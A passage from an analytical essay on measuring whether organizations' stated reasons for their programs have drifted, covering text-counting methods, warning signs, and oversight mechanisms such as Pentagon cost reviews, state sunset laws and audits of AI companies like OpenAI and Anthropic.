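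Another solution is to compare the same pages at two dates. Nost and his colleagues did this and found that mentions of "climate change" had fallen by 38 percent. New pages can't distort this figure, but the method misses what an organization says on them. For example, the sample did not include a new website the Trump administration had created about oil and gas from shale and similar rock.

### Why two kinds of document disagree

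OpenAI's tax filing and its web articles have different purposes. The mission statement in the filing is so short that a single edit can remove every mention of safety. The articles announce products, describe tests and respond to public worries. A company that releases more powerful products will have more safety tests to write about, whether or not its mission has changed.

Both trends can therefore be accurate. The filing is better evidence of what OpenAI has formally committed to, while the articles better reflect what it wants customers and the public to hear. Tracking the two trends separately is better because a combined score would hide the difference between them.

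Document length can also create an apparent difference where there is none. Wilfley and her colleagues found "ethics" or a related word in 3.8 percent of the web articles and 17.2 percent of the publications (31 of 180). They suggest that academic readers expect some mention of ethics, and that outside co-authors encourage it. Both explanations are plausible, but research papers are usually much longer than web articles. If writers of both used such a word about once every 50,000 words, a 1,000-word article would have a 2 percent chance of containing one, and a 10,000-word paper would have an 18 percent chance. Length alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one they found.

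The 30 publications in their main collection can't be used to settle this, because the researchers selected them for containing the word. They are more useful for showing how OpenAI's researchers used it. In 24 of them, it appeared three times or fewer, often in a footnote, a dataset's name, or a guideline about forbidden content.

### When a word changes its meaning

According to the table, OpenAI's articles mentioned "policy" 143 times in 2017, 10 times in 2020 and 122 times in 2024. The two peaks can't be compared as a measure of interest in government, because the word's use shifted from engineering to governance. Most of the early mentions came from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. There, a policy is the rule by which the program chooses its next action, and the typical phrases were "policy gradient" and "train policy". By 2023 and 2024,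 the phrases included "usage policy" and "policy proposals".

Embeddings help find such changes when there are too many phrases to read. A computer model turns each phrase into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers often treat each list as an arrow and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and "policy gradient" was (1, 0), "train policy" was (0.96, 0.28) and "usage policy" was (0, 1). The similarity would be 0.96 between "policy gradient" and "train policy", and 0 between "policy gradient" and "usage policy". A program could then sort the phrases into an engineering group and a governance group, even though all three contain the word "policy".

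Wilfley and her colleagues applied this to common two- and three-word phrases. A program grouped the phrases by similarity, and the researchers read and named the groups. Topics such as security, governance and public engagement overlapped on the website, with safety at the centre, but were more separate in the publications.

The phrases also show that the use of "safe" changed. In 2019, many mentions referred to Safety Gym, OpenAI's software for testing learning programs. By 2023 and 2024, they included "safety risk" and the name of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Some of the 687 mentions in 2024 were just the committee's name, which would appear in any article about the committee, whatever it did.

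To look for a replacement rationale, an outsider could collect every sentence that gives a reason for the organization's work and use sentence embeddings to find those least similar to any founding premise. Those sentences are worth reading closely, but similarity scores are not enough to establish whether the rationale has changed. Embeddings often handle negation badly, so "we will pause if the safeguards are not ready" and "we will not pause if the safeguards are not ready" may score as very similar, even though the outsider needs to find that difference.

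### Reading without the dates

A reader who expects an organization to have changed will tend to find that it has. To guard against this, researchers can remove the dates from the passages, shuffle them, and give them to at least two people with the same written questions. Useful questions are which reason a passage gives for the work, and whether it names anything that would make the organization stop. Researchers should also remove the names of products and leaders, since these can show when a passage was written. For example, a passage that mentions ChatGPT can't be older than late 2022.

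The readers also need to agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose they agree on 85 of 100 passages and would have agreed on 50 by guessing. They have then achieved 35 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, a score of 0.7. A score near zero means the questions are too vague or the passages too ambiguous for the results to be worth reporting.

Even simple reading catches things that counting words does not. Wilfley and her colleagues found that the web article with the most mentions of "ethics" announced a new compliance officer and used the word only in his previous job title at Uber. At least two of the researchers discussed each unclear case, but they do not report hiding the articles' dates from whoever read them.

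Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, relied much more on judgment to measure excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He scored 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven technology executives and investors, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He marked sentences that expressed or contradicted 12 beliefs reflecting this trust, as well as responses to worries about AI. He then counted the marks per thousand words, giving some double weight, and subtracted the total against technology from the total in favour.

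In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four that overvalue efficiency (weight 1). That is three and two sentences per thousand words, so they add 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points to the total in favour.

Scores rose from the earlier text to the later one for five of the seven people. This is weak evidence of a general trend, because if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the seven would rise about 23 percent of the time.

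Pérez-Urbina warns that a difference between two texts may reflect the audience, the purpose or recent events rather than a change of belief. His sample illustrates the problem. Amodei's earlier text was a speech about Anthropic's safety policy at a government summit on AI safety, and his later one was an essay about the good that AI could do. Altman's score rose sharply in the two months between a newspaper article in July 2024 and a post on his own website that September.

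Pérez-Urbina's choice of texts made this problem worse. Where he had a choice, he preferred two different types of text by the same person, but a comparison over time needs texts of the same type. He also doesn't report using a second reader or trying to hide the dates. Because his method adds points for proposing a technical solution to a risk, an executive who described new safeguards in detail could seem to have become less critical of technology.

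### Comparing words with decisions

Better measurement would not show whether a stated reason influenced any decision. The wording can change while the work stays the same. In a 2018 survey that Nost and his colleagues cite, 31 percent of respondents at the Environmental Protection Agency agreed that they avoided working on climate change or using the term. The agency changed the name of its Climate Ready Water Utilities program to Creating Resilient Water Utilities. Some staff may have changed the words to protect the work, so someone who counted only words could wrongly conclude that a program's purpose had changed.

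The work can also change while the wording stays the same, especially if the organization knows outsiders are watching. An employee of the same agency told a reporter that nobody wanted to edit its website for fear of news stories about the changes. An organization can keep its wording without committing any resources, so decisions about spending, staffing and product releases are better evidence.

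Li and colleagues compared what the oil companies said about clean energy with what they spent on it. Shell's annual report mentioned "low-carbon energy" 59 times in 2009 and 503 times in 2020. Clean energy made up 1.33 percent of Shell's capital spending from 2010 to September 2018. The spending figure covers a shorter period, and Shell might have spent more after 2018. However, it had promised $1 billion to $2 billion a year for 2018 to 2020, and the only figure it disclosed for those years was $0.9 billion, for 2020. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 assessment, similarly compares 16 AI companies' promises with their conduct.

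OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. In mid-2023, it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources familiar with the team's work who said the team never received that share. The New Yorker later put the actual share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites. OpenAI's web articles mentioned safety most often that same year.

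These reports rely partly on unnamed sources, and their percentages are hard to compare with OpenAI's promise, which was 20 percent of the computing power it had in 2023. If that total had since grown fivefold, an invented figure, the promised amount would equal 4 percent of the new total. A team with 2 percent of the new total would then have had half of what OpenAI promised, while a team with 2 percent of the 2023 total would have had a tenth. If the reports are right, the team received far less than OpenAI promised in either case. The reports don't show that OpenAI's total spending on safety fell, because other teams also worked on it.

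Outsiders would struggle to measure that total even with good access. A cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but it is much harder to tell whether an experiment is for safety or for making AI more capable, and some experiments do both.

Staffing changes can mislead in a similar way, since a company can rename a team or move its members without changing their work. Tracking what named researchers publish after a move helps show whether their work changed. Release decisions are most informative when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022, although a release would probably have brought it customers. That decision is better evidence than articles about safety that the company's stated concern about speeding up AI affected what it did.

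## Choosing early warning signs and outside checks

Decisions about money and staff are better evidence than words, but outsiders usually hear about them late. The first reports that OpenAI's superalignment team had not received its promised computing power came out about a year after the promise. Until such evidence appears, outsiders have to rely on weaker signs or on someone with the power to demand an answer.

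### Five signs

Each of these can appear before a program's leaders announce a new reason:

1. Leaders stop mentioning a premise, without saying that it has lapsed.
2. They give different reasons to different audiences.
3. They loosen a stopping condition as the program comes close to meeting it.
4. Staff leave and say that the program's purpose is why.
5. Leaders restrict who may ask why the program continues, or who may answer.

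In the table, "none set" means that the program had no stopping condition to loosen.

| Case | What happened to the reason | Premise dropped | Reasons differ by audience | Condition loosened | Staff leave over purpose | Asking why restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | One of two lapsed | Partly | Yes | Yes, for the Alsos mission | Yes, one | Yes |
| MIRV, 1969–74 | One of two mostly lapsed | No | Yes | None set | Unknown | No |
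| Space Shuttle, 1970–72 | Lapsed, weak replacement | Yes | Yes | None set | Unknown | No |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1969–89 | Lapsed | No | Yes | None set | Unknown | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2021–26 | Several weak replacements | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| March of Dimes, 1955–58 | Sound succession | Unknown | Partly | None set | No, but donors left later | No |
| OpenAI, 2017–19 | Sound, if it had to be a leading developer | Partly | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown |
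| Anthropic, 2023–26 | Purpose kept, promise to pause dropped | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Super Collider, 1987–93 | Still held | No | Yes | None set | Unknown | No |

Organizations almost everywhere give different audiences different reasons for a program, because people seeking support naturally tell each listener what that listener cares about. This happened even at the Super Collider, whose original reason still held. Different reasons are a stronger warning sign when they conflict, as Anthropic's accounts to the public and to investors did in 2023.

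A dropped premise is easy to find by comparing successive documents. But this check alone would have missed the MIRV and Soviet germ weapons programs, where officials kept repeating an outdated premise because it still persuaded people. Premises also drop out when an organization changes course for good reasons, as OpenAI's talk of openness partly did before 2019.

Few programs have a written stopping condition, so the third sign can rarely appear. Anthropic removed its promise to pause just as the promise was about to matter, which looks bad. But the 2023 policy already contained an early version of the company's argument for the removal, so judging the change by its timing alone would be too harsh.

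Only one scientist is known to have resigned from the Manhattan Project over the news that Germany had given up on building a bomb, so a lack of resignations is weak evidence that a program is still justified. Supporters can also leave after a good decision, as the polio charity's donors did.

Restrictions on asking why appear in three of the first five cases and, as far as anyone knows, in none of the last four. This makes them the best of the five signs, although two of the three programs were secret weapons projects that would have restricted questions anyway. A ban on discussing reasons is a stronger sign than a ban on discussing technical details. Security officers forbade Rotblat to say why he was leaving Los Alamos. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.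 OpenAI then dropped the practice.

Shoreham would have shown hardly any of these signs, because its purpose barely changed while LILCO's finances made stopping harder. Nine cases with known outcomes can suggest which signs to prefer, but we can't estimate error rates from them.

### What one sign is worth

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 programs have drifted to a weak reason, and that a warning sign appears in 80 percent of those 300 and 40 percent of the other 700. (These figures are invented.) The sign then appears in 240 drifted programs and 280 others. Seeing it raises the probability of drift from 30 percent to about 46 percent, but the program is still more likely not to have drifted.

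Suppose a second sign has the same rates and is independent of the first within each group. Among drifted programs, those with the first sign are then no more likely than the rest to have the second, and the same is true among the others. Both signs appear in 192 drifted programs and 112 others, so the probability of drift rises to 63 percent.

Warning signs are rarely independent, because one event can cause several of them. When someone sues a company, its lawyers may tell staff not to discuss its purpose and may also remove old promises from its website. An outsider would see two signs, but the lawsuit would have caused both, whether or not the company had drifted. Suppose that after the first sign appears, the second follows in 90 percent of drifted programs and 80 percent of the others. Seeing both then raises the probability of drift to only 49 percent, barely more than the first sign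 alone does. It helps to ask whether a single event could explain every sign on the list.

A rare sign can be more informative than a common one. If a sign appears in 20 percent of drifted programs but only 2 percent of the others, seeing it raises the probability of drift from 30 to 81 percent. A ban on discussing the reasons for a program may be such a sign. The absence of a common sign is also informative. In the first example, a program without the sign has only a 12.5 percent chance of having drifted.

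These results also depend heavily on the starting figure. If only 10 percent of programs had drifted, the first sign would raise the probability of drift to 18 percent. Nobody has counted how many real programs have drifted, so an outsider who sees one or two signs has good grounds to ask for documents but not to accuse anyone.

### Cost reviews at the Pentagon

Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act of 1982, the Pentagon has to tell Congress when a major weapons program's cost per unit grows too fast. A "critical breach" is growth of at least 25 percent over the current estimate or 50 percent over the original one. The defence secretary must then end the program unless the Pentagon certifies five things:

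- The program is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement.
- The new cost estimate is reasonable.
- The program matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers can control the cost.

*Updates to Selected Analyses from the Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (Houston, Anton and colleagues, 2021) gives the Pentagon's official list of breaches. From 1997 to 2020, 42 of 215 major programs had a critical breach. The Pentagon ended four of those 42 instead of certifying them: a Navy missile defence system, two helicopters and a radio. In nine other entries, the decision to end the program caused the breach, because it spread development costs over fewer units.

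Even the figure of four is uncertain. *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, covers 1997 to 2009 and counts only two programs that the Pentagon declined to certify. According to the study, nobody can tell whether the breach led to the cancellation of one of the helicopters, which was meant for the president.

Congress strengthened the law in 2009 by making termination the default after a critical breach. Only one of the four terminations followed a breach reported after that change. The threat of a review may still have made managers more careful, since critical breaches became less common after 2006. But Houston and colleagues note that better cost estimates could also explain the decline.

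Before 2006 the Pentagon could loosen the law's test and avoid a breach by revising the estimate it used to measure cost growth. When Congress added the original estimate as a second benchmark, 11 programs had to report overruns that the old rule had let them omit. But Congress also let 25 programs replace their original estimates with their current ones, which erased their past growth from the comparison.

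A breach isn't always a sign of trouble, either. Suppose a plane costs $10 billion to develop and $100 million each to build. If the Air Force buys 100, each costs $200 million including development. If it decides it needs only 50, each costs $300 million, which is a critical breach even though the program now costs $5 billion less. A program that stays on budget can also lose its reason without a breach.

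### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the planned replacement for Minuteman III, the land-based missile that once carried MIRVs. The Air Force reported a critical breach in January 2024. That July the Department of Defense certified the program at an estimated cost of $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than the 2020 estimate. It also withdrew Sentinel's approval to enter engineering development and told the Air Force to restructure the program.

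The Pentagon justified continuing by arguing that the country still needed land-based missiles to deter attack and that its rivals were modernising their own forces. Critics quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Sentinel ICBM Costs "Unacceptable and Unsustainable," Say Critics* objected that the department had avoided considering alternatives. The Pentagon had compared options that could meet a requirement for 400 missiles through 2070. A program can pass that comparison and still be unnecessary if the argument for 400 missiles is out of date.

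The design has since changed. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos, but decided in spring 2025 that building new ones would control costs better. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that it now plans 450, of which up to 120 could be on land it would have to buy. New cost figures were still not ready in September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reports that the Air Force expected a new decision on engineering development by the end of the year. That would be a natural time to repeat the comparison with alternatives, this time including smaller forces.

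Cost reviews give outsiders an estimate with a date and an official who takes responsibility for continuing the program, but they reveal much less about why the cost grew. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Price of the Sentinel Nuclear Weapons Program Keeps Going Up* points out that the Pentagon did not publish its analysis of what caused Sentinel's overrun. Even the reports that Congress receives vary in quality. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) notes that some attribute the breach to cost growth without explaining what caused the growth.

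### State sunset laws

Reviewers under state sunset laws first ask whether anyone still needs the program, a question that the cost reviews mostly skip. The legislature sets a date on which an agency will close unless lawmakers vote to keep it. Texas lawmakers usually renew an agency for 12 years at a time. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 bodies are on the schedule, though a few, such as river authorities, can't be abolished through this process.

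The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas lawmakers abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, about 7 for every 100 reviews. They abolished another 54 but moved or merged their functions. In 2025, for example, they closed the Texas Lottery Commission and gave the lottery to another department. Closing the fever institute in the same way would leave the virus in the freezers, under a different organization.

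In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Baugus and Bose (2015) collected 505 recent reviews from 11 states and found that 104 of them (21 percent) ended a board or law. Ohio accounts for 79 of those 104 because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11 percent.

These rates are not high. If Texas reviews each agency every 12 years, 7 endings per 100 reviews works out to about 0.6 percent of agencies a year, or about 1.3 percent with transfers and mergers included. Lewis found a rate of 3.9 percent a year for American federal agencies, few of which had automatic end dates. The agencies and definitions differ too much for a strict comparison, but an end date doesn't obviously make closure more common.

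The effect of sunset laws may also fade. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, cites counts of 271 state bodies ended in the first six years of these laws, but only 325 in total by January 1989, more than six years later. Perhaps the early reviews removed the bodies that nobody would defend. By January 1989, 12 of the 36 states that adopted sunset laws had also suspended or repealed them. Most of those 12 had part-time legislators with too few expert staff to do the reviews properly.

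Sunset reviews still give outsiders more information than a cost report does. In Texas, the agency publishes a self-assessment, the commission's staff publish a separate assessment of the agency, and anyone can testify at a hearing. Staff can also take confidential comments before they write their report, which gives employees a way to raise doubts. The public never sees those comments and can't tell how much private lobbying influenced the final vote.

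A sunset law is useful because the agency closes if lawmakers do nothing, so its supporters have to make their case again. An AI developer would need much more frequent reviews than an agency does, because Anthropic alone issued four versions of its scaling policy between February and May 2026.

### Tracking AI companies' policies

No law sets an end date for frontier developers, so outsiders depend mainly on what the companies publish. The Midas Project, a small American non-profit, monitors AI companies' web pages for changes to their safety policies. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework, which the company published three months later. Other groups grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, does this in its AI Safety Index.

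Trackers can detect a changed sentence within days, whereas the mission statement in a tax return may take almost a year to come out. But trackers can't show a company's unpublished internal rules, or whether its staff follow the published ones. A company that knows about the trackers may also write vaguer policies that it will rarely need to edit.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, has required the largest AI developers to publish any important change to their safety framework within 30 days, along with a justification. This gives outsiders a dated explanation they can test. But the requirement doesn't cover statements of purpose, and nobody has to approve the justification before the change takes effect.

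The trackers can become targets. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its restructuring, including the Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it, was behind the groups. This resembles the fifth warning sign, but a company defending a lawsuit has a legitimate interest in who is funding its critics. The breadth of the request is better evidence of the warning sign than the subpoena itself, because OpenAI doesn't need a group's correspondence with journalists to find out whether Musk funded it.

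### Protecting whistleblowers

Someone inside a program may know years before the public does that its leaders no longer believe the stated reason. The California law protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally.

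Rotblat's news would probably not have qualified. He had learned that Germany was not building a bomb, which was neither a new danger nor a crime. An AI researcher who discovers that executives privately don't believe there is a race with China would be in a similar position, unless the company had misled someone it had a duty to tell the truth. For example, since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, federal securities law has protected its employees who report that it has deceived shareholders, which could cover a false account of why it is building more powerful models.

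Legal protection also helps only if someone wants to speak. When an insider comes forward, outsiders may get private memos that show when leaders knew a premise had failed. But the insider chose which memos to share, so outsiders should ask what the remaining papers contain.

### Amodei's proposals and the White House accord

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined legislation for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

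Inside evaluators would see the most, including unreleased models and the results of failed tests. Outsiders could check the waiting period more easily if companies had to announce when it starts and ends. Of these measures, only the power to block training could stop a program against its leaders' wishes. But all five concern how dangerous a model is, so a company could pass every test without showing that its original reason for building such models still held.

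Axios (2026) reports in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules in their own favour. Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. The objection is weaker if the rules apply only to companies training the most powerful models. The waiting period would also most set back the leading company, which at present may well be Anthropic.

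Voluntary checks will arrive sooner. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors have to check.

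An internal safety team can see almost everything, but its members work for the people they may need to contradict. OpenAI's superalignment team lasted less than a year despite its public mandate. Outside auditors are more independent, but a company that picks and pays its own auditor can replace one who causes trouble. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, which is one reason the law holds them to detailed standards.

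How much the public learns will depend on whether the auditors publish their findings and what they leave out. A published report could show whether a company's controls exist and work, but an auditor who checks only controls won't examine whether the program is still justified. The standards due in January could fix this with little extra work by requiring each company to list the premises behind its decision to build more powerful models, and requiring the auditor to report every year which of them the company's internal papers still support.
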